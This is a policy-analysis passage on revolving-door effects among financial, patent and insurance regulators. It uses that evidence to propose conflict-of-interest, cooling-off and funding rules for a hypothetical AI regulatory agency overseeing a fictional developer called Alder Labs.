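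Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that examiners and firms made deals, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. They also warn against rushing to ban examiners from moving to private firms, because the chance of a good private job may attract talented examiners and make them work harder.

State insurance commissioners, who have more power than patent examiners, judge whether insurers have enough capital to pay their customers' claims. In *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, Tenekedjieva (2021) found that 38% of commissioners worked in the insurance industry after their terms and that these commissioners were more lenient on insurers' finances. During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10%. At the top of her range, she estimates that lenient regulation could cost customers $27 billion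 a year in excess premiums.

Commissioners who later join insurers may differ from the others in character or politics, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that job prospects made them lenient. Emery and Faccio report that Tenekedjieva also found stricter oversight where state laws limited commissioners' moves into industry. This is stronger evidence because the laws directly changed commissioners' job prospects, though states that pass such laws may also be stricter in other ways.

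### Lawyers at the SEC

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms.

The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally. They did not use wins, because the parties settled 93% of the cases. Charging an executive antagonises influential people, which is risky for a lawyer who may soon need a job.

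SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages in their cases, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The clearest result was for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. These firms seem to have wanted people who could build a strong case.

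However, some lawyers' enforcement was weaker on some measures. These were Washington-based lawyers who later joined these specialist firms and lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff, perhaps because contacts matter more than courtroom skill in such jobs.

The best lawyers may win more and receive more job offers, whatever their motives. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for law school and experience, and argued that if ability alone explained the results, all departing lawyers would have looked tough, including those who joined other kinds of firm. But specialist firms may be better at spotting able lawyers, so the study can't fully separate talent from effort.

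A larger gap is that the researchers could see only cases the SEC had filed. If a lawyer helped a future employer's client by dropping an investigation, the case never entered the data. The SEC does not release the names of those it investigated but did not charge. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

### Bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) examines regulators' job moves rather than their decisions. It compares 34,064 career histories of current and former bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site, with the most severe enforcement orders in each state and year, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice.

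More regulators left for banks when enforcement was harsh, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. More people also joined the regulatory agencies in those periods, so the agencies still gained staff overall. This fits the regulatory schooling theory, in which people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge.

It also fits a simpler explanation, that banks in trouble need people who know how to deal with regulators. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites a 2022 study which found that audit firms also hired former staff of their inspector, the PCAOB, after it had criticised their work. Neither pattern shows whether the people who left had been strict themselves. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and note that it can't rule out favours by individual officials.

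Research on bank regulators found that the most educated left soonest. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

### After the move

A former official can help a company even if she never did it a favour while in office. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial companies that hired former financial regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. They found that on the day a hire was announced, the company's shares rose by an average of 0.6% more than its industry's, and by 0.8% more if the recruit became a director or one of the top three executives.

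Investors therefore expected these hires to be valuable, but the rise in share prices doesn't show why. A company might profit from a director's expertise in managing risk or from her contacts at the regulator. Shive and Forster found that companies became less risky in the quarter after the hire, especially when the recruit came from a regulator that monitors financial soundness, which suggests that expertise mattered. But a company that had already decided to take less risk might hire a former regulator as part of that plan, so the recruit may not have caused the change.

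Evidence from government contracts is less reassuring. Emery and Faccio examined 420,153 people in senior jobs at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018, and linked them to earlier work at 187 federal agencies. After a company hired someone who had left government within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the move. Companies that hired people who had been out of government for longer saw no such increase, presumably because those people's knowledge and contacts were out of date.

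Contracts that companies won after hiring former officials also cost the government more. The companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate these contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. These effects were concentrated in simple contracts, where unforeseen difficulties are a less plausible explanation. The companies may have hired former officials because they expected more government business, so the study doesn't prove that the hires led to the contracts. The findings also may not apply to regulators, because buying goods is a different job from regulating companies.

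Outright corruption does happen. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, inflated the price of a $23.5 billion deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, which later hired her. She went to prison for nine months. But Emery and Faccio found only limited evidence that companies gained contracts before hiring an official, and they could not link those gains to the most powerful officials.

The clearest evidence on the value of contacts comes from lobbying. A 2012 study by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen looked at Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had been on that senator's staff lost about 24% of their revenue. They still knew as much about legislation, so the loss measures what clients had been paying for the connection. It doesn't measure how much the connection changed the law.

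### Officials who come from industry

There are fewer studies of incoming staff, and their findings conflict. 1979 research on the Federal Communications Commission found that commissioners from the broadcasting industry were more likely to favour broadcasters. Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of the same commission found that an industry background made little difference to how commissioners voted. According to Lucca and colleagues, Cohen also found that commissioners bound for industry jobs became friendlier to the industry in their final year.

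For a smaller sample of 195 SEC lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues had information on the lawyers' earlier jobs. Lawyers who came from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

The comparison also leaves out lawyers who move between the SEC and representing shareholders who sue companies, because there are hardly any. An article in ProMarket reports that only five of the SEC enforcement lawyers employed in 2019 had done such work, and that none of those employed in 2015 left to do it. If nearly all the lawyers have a corporate background or hope for a corporate job, they may share the cultural capture described earlier, and comparing them with one another can't detect it.

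Duchin and Wang traced the careers of people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% worked there afterwards. An agency took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had gone through the revolving door, and the total value of its penalties was 486% higher.

These heads were not passive, but the numbers probably overstate how much stricter they were. A few giant settlements can dominate a total, and investigations often begin years before a new head arrives. Duchin and Wang compared heads of the same agency and adjusted for the year, which removes some of this distortion. They also found that heads with revolving-door careers were 45% to 60% more likely to oversee unusually long or complicated rules. The regulatory schooling theory predicts this, and a complicated rule can be a burden without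 protecting anyone.

### Evidence on cause

Most of these studies identify officials who wanted industry jobs by looking at who later took one, so they miss those who hoped for an offer and never got it. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found a way to detect this interest while officials were still in government.

Federal law restricts senior officials from contacting their former agency for a year after they leave, but only if their basic pay reaches a set level. Officials can avoid the restriction by staying just below that level. Using employment records for 22 million federal workers, economists found suspicious clusters of staff just under the threshold at 35 agencies. In those agencies, about 31% of staff appeared to have accepted roughly $11,000 less in pay to avoid the restriction, partly by turning down promotions.

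SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and a cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. This is good evidence that the restriction caused the behaviour, and that many officials value a future private job enough to give something up for it.

It does not show that they regulate differently. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that the 35 agencies with clusters imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, and that their rules cost less to follow. But some of the 35, such as the National Institutes of Health, mostly hand out grants and so have other reasons to write few rules. The economists adjusted for expected private pay and each agency's powers, but accept that this part of their evidence isn't causal.

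According to Duchin and Wang, the same team reported in 2022 that SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions once the restriction covered them. If that is right, the hope of a private job had been making them hold back, which seems to contradict the finding that departing lawyers were tougher. Both results can be true if job prospects discourage lawyers from opening cases but encourage them to fight hard in the cases they do open. However, the increase in enforcement actions may have had another cause, because Mary Jo White, who became SEC chair in 2013, promised to pursue even minor violations.

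Estimates of what would happen without the restriction are even less certain. In their July 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculated that abolishing it would make regulators 1.3% more lenient and save companies $457 million a year in compliance costs. A summary by Drexel's LeBow business school gives almost 3% and about $340 million. In both versions, recruitment would hardly change.

### Why the results differ

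The jobs in these studies differ in how much other people can see and in what the next employer wants.

| Official | Who can see the decision | Typical next employer | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | The applicant, and a supervisor who rarely objects | Law firms that file patents | Tabakovic and Wollmann: more patents for later employers |
| Insurance commissioner | Few people understand an insurer's full accounts | Insurers | Tenekedjieva: more leniency |
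| SEC trial lawyer | Judges, opposing lawyers and the press | Law firms that defend companies | deHaan and colleagues: tougher in cases already filed |
| Bank examiner | The bank and its regulators | Banks | Lucca and colleagues: more departures when enforcement is harsh |
| Head of a federal agency | Everyone | Companies of many kinds | Duchin and Wang: more enforcement |

Patent examiners have a lot of discretion, and their names appear on the decisions they send to law firms, so the firms know who was generous. An SEC lawyer who went easy in court would do so in front of a judge and the people she hoped to impress.

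Visibility doesn't explain everything, because bank examiners' scores are secret, yet the comparison of state and federal examiners described earlier found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of bank jobs. It may matter more whether an official can help one particular employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners favoured the firms that later hired them, while deHaan and colleagues tested whether departing lawyers were tougher in general. An official could be tough in general and still favour a future employer.

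Employers can value both skill and favours when they hire from credit rating agencies. Elisabeth Kempf tracked 245 analysts at Moody's, which rates the safety of loans and bonds. Emery and Faccio report that she found investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, but that each bank was also more likely to hire analysts who had been lenient towards it.

Inspectors at an AI agency would resemble patent examiners in some ways. They would judge confidential test results, the company would know who had signed the report, and only a handful of developers could offer them comparable work. A developer hiring people to find flaws in its own models would also have good reason to choose the inspector who had found the most. The risk of favouritism would therefore be greater in unrecorded choices, such as which test to skip, than in published findings.

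### Moves between AI companies and government

Government bodies that test AI have recruited from AI companies because few other people had tested advanced models. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2024 and left its successor, CAISI, around July 2026. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute after working at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI.

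Others have gone from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister whose government founded the UK institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios was the U.S. government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office.

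These careers show that people move between government and industry, but they don't show that anyone did a company a favour. Officials at testing bodies that cannot block a model also have fewer favours to offer than officials at a licensing agency would. An official at CAISI could soften a report or choose an easier test, but could not approve a product.

Collin Burns had the shortest tenure and the most obvious connection to a company. A former Anthropic researcher, he became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left within days. The White House removed him after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Burns had no time to influence policy, so his case doesn't show whether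 former employees favour their old companies.

Burns's removal could be seen as a precaution against bias or as punishment for working at a company the White House disliked. Either way, it may discourage other specialists from leaving AI companies for government. Had he stayed, his independence would have been tested in June, when the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks over security concerns. People would have questioned any part he played in that decision, whichever side he took.

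Chris Fall, who replaced him, had spent much of his career in government, including at the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration gave no reason, and nothing public suggests that an AI company had offered him a job. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director.

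CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two unnamed former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the President could bring it more money and attention.

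The missing reports also make the effect of job moves harder to study, because nobody outside government can compare how a departing official treated her next employer with how she treated its rivals. Even a full record might contain too few decisions. Researchers would need roughly 500 decisions on later employers and 500 on other companies to reliably detect a gap of 8.5 percentage points, like the one among patent examiners. An agency that decided 20 licence applications a year would take 50 years to produce that many, even if half involved a future employer.

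When an inspector leaves for a developer, the agency could have a colleague rerun a sample of the tests she did at that company and look for any she dropped.

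## What conflict-of-interest rules should bind the agency's staff?

Federal ethics law would already bar the agency's staff from deciding matters in which they have money at stake, and would limit whom they could lobby after leaving. It would not stop an inspector from taking a job at a company the day after she finished examining it. Regulators of nuclear power, medicines, securities and banks have stricter staff rules, all of which Congress could borrow from. It would need separate rules to address shares in private companies and the small number of AI employers.

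### What federal law already forbids

The main rule for current staff is *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a criminal statute. An executive branch employee may not take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that will affect his own finances. The ban also applies if the matter will affect the finances of his spouse, his minor children, a general partner, any organisation he serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, or anyone with whom he is negotiating for a job. The statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, counts advising and investigating as taking part, as well as deciding. An auditor who owned part of Alder Labs, the fictional developer from earlier sections, could therefore not even recommend a decision on its licence.

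A "particular matter" is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. Alder's application is a particular matter. A testing rule that applies only to frontier developers probably is too, because there are so few of them. A national plan for economic growth is too broad to qualify.

The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires recusal, or standing aside from a matter, when the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the employee's interests, unless a waiver or an exemption applies. One exemption has long let employees ignore holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company, but it does not cover shares in private companies.

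A separate impartiality rule covers relationships instead of money. Employees should normally stay out of a case if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, including cases that involve anyone who employed them in the past year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff the example of an inspector who worked for the plant's owner within the previous year, or whose brother is an officer of the company. Breaking this rule is a disciplinary offence, not a crime, and the agency can let the employee take part if its need for him outweighs the concern about his impartiality.

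Senior officials file public reports of their assets and income. Many others, probably including most of an AI agency's engineers, would file confidential reports that only ethics staff and supervisors see. Some appointees also sign a written agreement. In one published by the Office of Government Ethics, a future US Chief Technology Officer promises to observe section 208 and accepts personal responsibility for understanding it.

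The official who appointed an employee can waive section 208 in writing if the employee's financial interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their work.

*18 USC 207* limits the communications and appearances that people who have left government can make for someone else "with the intent to influence" officials. The limits depend on their government duties and pay, and the Office of Government Ethics' *5 CFR Part 2641* sets them out in detail.

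| Former official | May not contact the government for someone else about | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | A case involving specific parties, such as a licence or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially | Permanently |
| Anyone | Such a case that was under their official responsibility in their last year, even if they did not work on it | Two years |
| Senior staff | Any matter at all, before their former agency | One year |
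| Very senior officials | Any matter, before their former agency or certain high officials elsewhere | Two years |

According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, staff generally count as senior once their basic pay reaches 86.5% of a deputy secretary's salary, a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. An offence can bring a year in prison, or five years if wilful. These limits do not stop anyone from accepting a job.

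### Stricter rules at other regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bars its senior staff, and other staff with regulatory duties, from owning securities of companies on a list it publishes at least once a year. The ban also covers their spouses and minor children. The list includes reactor owners, licence applicants, reactor manufacturers, engineering firms that serve nuclear plants, and the parent companies of all of these. It also includes energy funds with more than a quarter of their assets in such companies.

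The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines securities broadly, to include debts, options and "contingent" interests. New staff have 90 days to sell prohibited securities and must recuse themselves from affected matters until they do. According to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*, an employee who has to sell can obtain a certificate that defers capital gains tax. The deferral removes one reason to ask for a waiver.

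The FDA has a similar ban for staff who file financial disclosures. They may not hold shares in a company that earns at least 10% of its sales from products the FDA regulates, or in a company without sales that works mainly in FDA-regulated fields. Staff who don't have to file may keep small holdings in these companies.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *5 CFR Part 4401* concentrates on trading, because its staff learn things that move share prices. Staff may not hold shares in firms that the Commission directly regulates, such as stockbrokers. They can own shares in most other companies but must get clearance before each trade, keep what they buy for at least six months, and report trades within five business days. They may not buy or sell the securities of a company under investigation.

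Bank regulators have the strictest rule on staff leaving for industry. In 2002 the examiner who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank in Washington retired and joined the bank. Senate investigators criticised the move, and in 2004 Congress restricted such moves. For one year after leaving, a senior examiner may not accept pay from a bank or its parent as an employee, director or consultant if they had continuing responsibility for that bank for at least two months of their final year. A regulator can fine an examiner who breaks the rule and order their removal from the bank.

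The EU's AI Act requires members of the expert panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to publish a declaration of interests. This is more open than American practice, where most technical staff disclose their interests in confidence. But the panel members are part-time advisers, and the Act sets no cooling-off period for them. EU officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it or attach conditions.

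### A researcher who arrives with shares

Suppose a researcher leaves Alder to join the agency. Alder paid him partly in stock units, now worth $2 million at the price of its last funding round. He has worked long enough to earn them, but they will not fully vest, or turn into shares, unless Alder goes public or someone buys it. If the agency refused Alder a licence and the company's value fell by a fifth, he would lose $400,000 on paper, so he would have a financial reason to want approval even if Alder offered him nothing.

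Section 208 applies to him even though he does not own a share yet, because his gain still depends on Alder's success. He must stay out of Alder's application and out of rules that apply only to frontier developers. He must also stay out of a rival's application if the result would directly affect Alder, which is quite likely with only about five companies competing. These restrictions deal with his conflict but leave him little of the work the agency hired him to do, so his manager would soon be tempted to ask for a waiver.

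Selling would solve the problem, but staff can meet the NRC's 90-day deadline only if their holdings can be sold. Shares in a private company usually can't be sold without its consent, and unvested units usually can't be sold at all. The NRC's chairman may grant a waiver where "legal constraints prevent divestiture". If an AI agency copied that clause, many recruits from AI companies could keep their holdings and merely recuse themselves. The SEC's rules would be even more generous, because they exempt shares and options earned at a former employer from the limits on holding and trading, as long as staff report them.

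Alder could instead buy back the units before he starts, but the price matters. Section 209 of the U.S. Code chapter *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) allows only the United States to pay officials' salaries. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), however, the Supreme Court held that this did not cover lump sums that Boeing had paid to executives before they took government posts. Under a separate ethics rule, a recruit must stay out of a former employer's cases for two years if it paid him more than $10,000 outside its normal pay scheme after learning about the government job.

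Once he has sold at a normal price and a year has passed, he could lead Alder's next audit. The federal rules would not specifically stop him from auditing a monitoring system he had designed.

### An evaluator who leaves for Alder

Suppose an evaluator spends three years testing Alder-4 for the agency, and Alder offers her a job on its safety team. Once she starts negotiating, section 208 treats Alder's financial interests as hers, and she must recuse herself. The section does not apply while she is only hoping for an offer, though evidence from patent examiners suggests she might already be lenient then.

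After she moves, she can never represent Alder before an agency or court over the licence she worked on. An application for Alder-5 would probably be a new matter, so if her pay was below the senior threshold, she could call her old colleagues about it as soon as she joined Alder.

Whatever her pay, she could help Alder without contacting the agency herself. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a senior SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. For a year she can't write to the SEC for a client or attend colleagues' meetings with its staff. But she can advise those colleagues beforehand and discuss SEC matters with Congress and other agencies. Alder's new employee could likewise draft its entire application, as long as somebody else signed it and dealt with the agency. She could also tell Alder which tests the agency runs, how its staff read the results and which weaknesses they tend to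 miss, and this would help Alder more than a call to the agency.

The permanent ban on lobbying after she leaves also doesn't cover general rules, only cases with specific parties. Suppose she helped write the agency's rule on testing for hacking ability. While she was in office, section 208 would have barred her from working on it if she owned shares in Alder, because the rule affects a small class of companies. But if she wasn't senior, she could lobby to weaken it as soon as she left.

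She would also know the test results of Alder's competitors. The criminal law against federal employees disclosing trade secrets is worded for current employees. Other laws protect the competitors' secrets, but it would be hard to prove that a suggestion she made in a meeting at Alder came from a rival's file.

The bank examiners' ban would prevent most of this for a year, because it forbids the paid job as well as the phone call. It might need adapting, because a bank examiner who cannot join one bank has thousands of others to choose from, whereas an evaluator at a small AI agency might have examined every frontier developer.

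### Waivers for White House advisers

David Sacks, an investor, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a temporary post with looser ethics rules. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025), the rules are looser because these employees are supposed to work no more than 130 days in any 365.

In March 2025, the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*. He later received a waiver on AI. Sacks sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 AI-linked technology investments. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called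 the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis.

Such waivers can be defended. Few people without investments in the industry know it as well as Sacks, and someone with several hundred small stakes has less reason to favour one company than someone with a single large one. But the crypto waiver let him work on rules for the whole industry, and an investor with hundreds of stakes may gain far more from such rules than from any decision about one company.

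Senators complained, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, that nobody outside government could verify the waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure was not public. Trump had dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the crypto waiver.

Sacks said in March 2026 that his White House role had ended. He then persuaded Trump to delay the executive order on testing AI models, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Section 207 applies only to people who contact the government on behalf of someone else, so it would not have covered Sacks if he was giving his own opinion, even if his investments stood to gain. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, planned to leave in June to start an outside institution that would influence technology policy.

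Section 208 had more effect on Stephen Miller, who became White House chief of staff after the midterm elections. Government lawyers had advised him to stay out of discussions of AI and space policy because his wife, Katie Miller, worked for SpaceX, which also develops AI. Hindustan Times' *Stephen Miller cleared to join all White House policy discussions* cites The Atlantic's report that she left the company, sold her shares and gave up her unvested stock. His recusal ended only after that. As the law intends, the couple had to choose between her stake and his full participation.

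The lawyers did not require Miller to recuse himself from matters involving companies that sponsored his wife's podcast, because they treated sponsorship differently from consulting contracts. That may be legally correct, but a company could have much the same reason to sponsor a podcast as to sign a consulting contract.

Staff outside the White House also receive waivers. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) reported in July that the government had let an SEC investigator keep stock in companies under investigation, and that the published document did not show the investigator's name. The SEC's ban on trading during an investigation may have made it difficult to sell the stock. But the SEC has hundreds of enforcement lawyers and could presumably have assigned somebody else. An AI agency with four specialists in model security would have more trouble finding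 a replacement.

### Do cooling-off rules change behaviour?

Rules that depend on pay change behaviour, partly by encouraging officials to avoid them. In their October 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found staff at 33 agencies clustering just below the salary at which the one-year limit begins. About half of the staff appear to respond, and the marginal employee gives up about $6,400 a year. These estimates differ noticeably from those in an earlier draft, so the existence of clustering is more certain than its size.

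They also give a formula for how much pay an official would sacrifice to avoid the limit:

share of pay given up = λ × θ × τ ÷ (*r* − *μ*)

Here *λ* is the yearly chance of a private job offer, *θ* is the attraction of private pay relative to government pay, *τ* is the share of future private earnings lost to the limit, *r* is the official's yearly discount rate, and *μ* is the yearly growth in pay. Suppose an official has a 10% chance of an offer each year, the two jobs are equally attractive, and a one-year limit takes up one of her 27 remaining working years. If *r* is 10% and *μ* is 4%, she would give up about 6% of her pay to avoid the limit. A two-year limit would double *τ* and raise this to about 12%. A longer cooling-off period therefore gives officials more reason to stay below the pay threshold.

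After a 2007 law, congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary could not lobby their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, which used staff records from 2001 to 2016, found that some staff likewise kept their pay below that threshold. They were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more at the start of their lobbying careers, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

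An AI agency would be especially open to this problem. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that clustering was concentrated at agencies that had broad powers, received little supervision from elected officials, and regulated higher-paying industries. Employees who stayed below the threshold also received nearly 30% more promotions than comparable colleagues, so the people who avoid the rules tend to be among the strongest staff.

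As the previous section mentioned, SEC lawyers appear to have become stricter once the limit covered them in 2014. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested this by comparing enforcement lawyers paid up to $5,000 above the threshold with those paid up to $5,000 below it in the same office and year. The two groups had been similar before 2014, but afterwards the lawyers above the threshold brought more cases, including more fraud cases and more contested cases. This partly answers the objection that a tougher SEC chair caused the rise, because she led both groups.

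But the lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. After the change, only 6% of those in the sample were above it, or roughly 60 observations. People who stayed above the threshold may have cared least about a private job and might have been strict anyway.

Other studies have found smaller or mixed effects. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research by Law and Long, which found that limits on the later jobs of state officials who set electricity prices temporarily lowered industrial prices but did not affect household prices. The officials also served shorter terms and had trouble finding private work, which may mean the state jobs attracted weaker candidates. Strickland found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators did not significantly reduce moves into lobbying.

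Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that a two-year limit would reduce the supply of federal staff by only 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%. Both effects are small because officials can avoid the limit. A rule they couldn't avoid would reduce leniency more but also deter more applicants. The Public Affairs Council's *What Revolving Door Laws Really Accomplish* discusses a Boston University study of state politicians, which found that such laws discouraged newcomers from running. That study covered only politicians, though, and nobody has tested the effect on AI specialists, who can earn far more in industry than most officials can.

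In the same model, doubling the expected penalty for being caught cuts leniency by 50% and the supply of staff by 4%. The 50% cut follows mostly from the assumption that the penalty rises with the square of leniency. If an official's benefit rises in proportion to her leniency, she will halve her leniency whenever such a penalty doubles. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agency should spend its effort on supervision instead of cooling-off periods.

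### Rules for an AI agency

The 2023 framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office called for "strong" conflict-of-interest rules but left their content open. Congress could start with the NRC's ban, including on contingent interests, and add a rule for shares that recruits cannot otherwise sell. Recruits could give up these shares before starting work or let the company buy them at a price set by an independent valuer. The agency would lose experienced applicants whose savings are mostly in such shares if they had no fair way to cash out. Anyone with an interest they could neither sell nor give up would be barred from all decisions about frontier developers.

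The list of banned companies should include suppliers and investors as well as developers. A chipmaker or cloud company that sells to every AI developer would lose money if a rule slowed the whole industry. The FDA's 10% test would be hard to apply to a company that sells advertising, cloud computing and AI together, so a published list would be simpler. The agency should update the list several times a year because AI companies often invest in one another.

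The rules also need to cover investment funds. An AI agency could follow the SEC, which exempts diversified mutual funds but not hedge funds, private equity or venture capital. It should be more careful with the NRC's 25% test. Applying that test to every fund might force staff to sell ordinary index funds, because a few large technology companies now make up so much of the stock market.

The agency could require staff to disclose grants and fellowships from the past three years and to treat each donor as a former employer, staying out of cases in which the donor was a party or held a large stake. Banning everyone who has taken such money would exclude much of the small pool of qualified people, because many AI safety researchers have had support from philanthropies with strong views on AI, including some whose donors made their money in the industry. The agency should not let an interested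 donor pay an employee's salary while the employee works there. Section 209 forbids this in general, but Congress has made exceptions, such as one for people on loan from universities.

Section 208 counts the holdings of a spouse and minor children, but not those of an unmarried partner, an adult child or a sibling. The impartiality rule covers some of these relationships but relies more on judgement. Because an early employee's shares in an AI company can be worth millions, it would be reasonable to require staff to recuse themselves over large stakes held by anyone in their household. An inspector should also have to declare that her brother works for Alder, though she should not have to investigate his savings.

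The cooling-off period should depend on what people did rather than what they earned, since officials can adjust their pay. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should vary with the agency that officials leave and the role they take up. An evaluator who examined Alder, for example, could not accept paid work from it, directly or through a consultancy, for one year, while a payroll clerk could join at once. The agency's leaders could face a two-year wait, because Emery and Faccio found that companies became more likely to win contracts only when they hired people who had left government within the previous two years. Everyone who drafted a rule on frontier developers would have to wait a year before lobbying on it.

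A year without work in one's field is a serious hardship. Evaluators could still join universities, nonprofits or companies they had not examined, and the agency could keep paying those who could not find such work. If ten evaluators earning $200,000 needed this each year, it would cost $2 million annually.

Waivers should be rare and public. The agency could publish each one within a week, with the employee's name, the approximate value of the holding, the matters covered and why no colleague could do the work. It could also publish how the employee voted or what she recommended. This would bring staff some unwelcome attention, which they could avoid by selling their shares or recusing themselves.

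Congress should put these rules in a statute, because presidents can change presidential ethics rules. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes how Obama, Trump and Biden each required appointees to sign a different ethics pledge. Trump revoked his own pledge as he left office in 2021 and Biden's when he returned in 2025.

Enforcement is the hardest choice. The Office of Government Ethics writes the general rules, each agency's ethics officials apply them, and the Justice Department prosecutes. An August count by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, which tracks federal prosecutions, listed only two in fiscal 2026 under the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). The low number may mean that most officials obey the law, but prosecutors also have little reason to look for an undeclared holding or a private conversation about a job.

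The agency's inspector general could check a random sample of disclosures against brokerage records and companies' shareholder lists. Congress could also give some of the duty to developers, who know whom they are hiring. If every licence barred its holder from employing anyone still in a cooling-off period, Alder would risk its right to sell Alder-4 by making the offer.

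## How could the agency be funded and staffed without depending on AI companies?

Conflict-of-interest rules can stop an inspector from owning shares in Alder Labs, the fictional developer. The rules help less if Alder's fees pay the inspector's salary and Alder helps decide how the agency spends them. The agency will also need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would inspect.

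### Who pays for existing regulators

Congress can fund a regulator with an appropriation, a yearly sum from general taxes. The regulator can also charge a company for work on that company's licence or inspection, or collect a levy from every company in the industry, including those it did no work for that year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million, of which the agency must collect $818.8 million in fees. Only $188.2 million of the fees comes from charges for particular licences and inspections, at a standard rate of $337 an hour. The rest comes from annual fees on licence holders, which work like a levy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) reports that fees provide $3.641 billion of the FDA's $7.069 billion budget. The FDA's *Financial Report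 to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows a much higher share for drug review alone.

| Regulator | Who pays | Share of budget from industry |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Reactor owners and other licence holders | 84% (fiscal 2026) |
| FDA, all work | Makers of drugs, devices, tobacco and other products | 52% (fiscal 2026) |
| FDA, prescription drug review | Drug makers | 77% (fiscal 2025) |
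| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks, according to size | Nearly all |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies and brokers | Nearly all |

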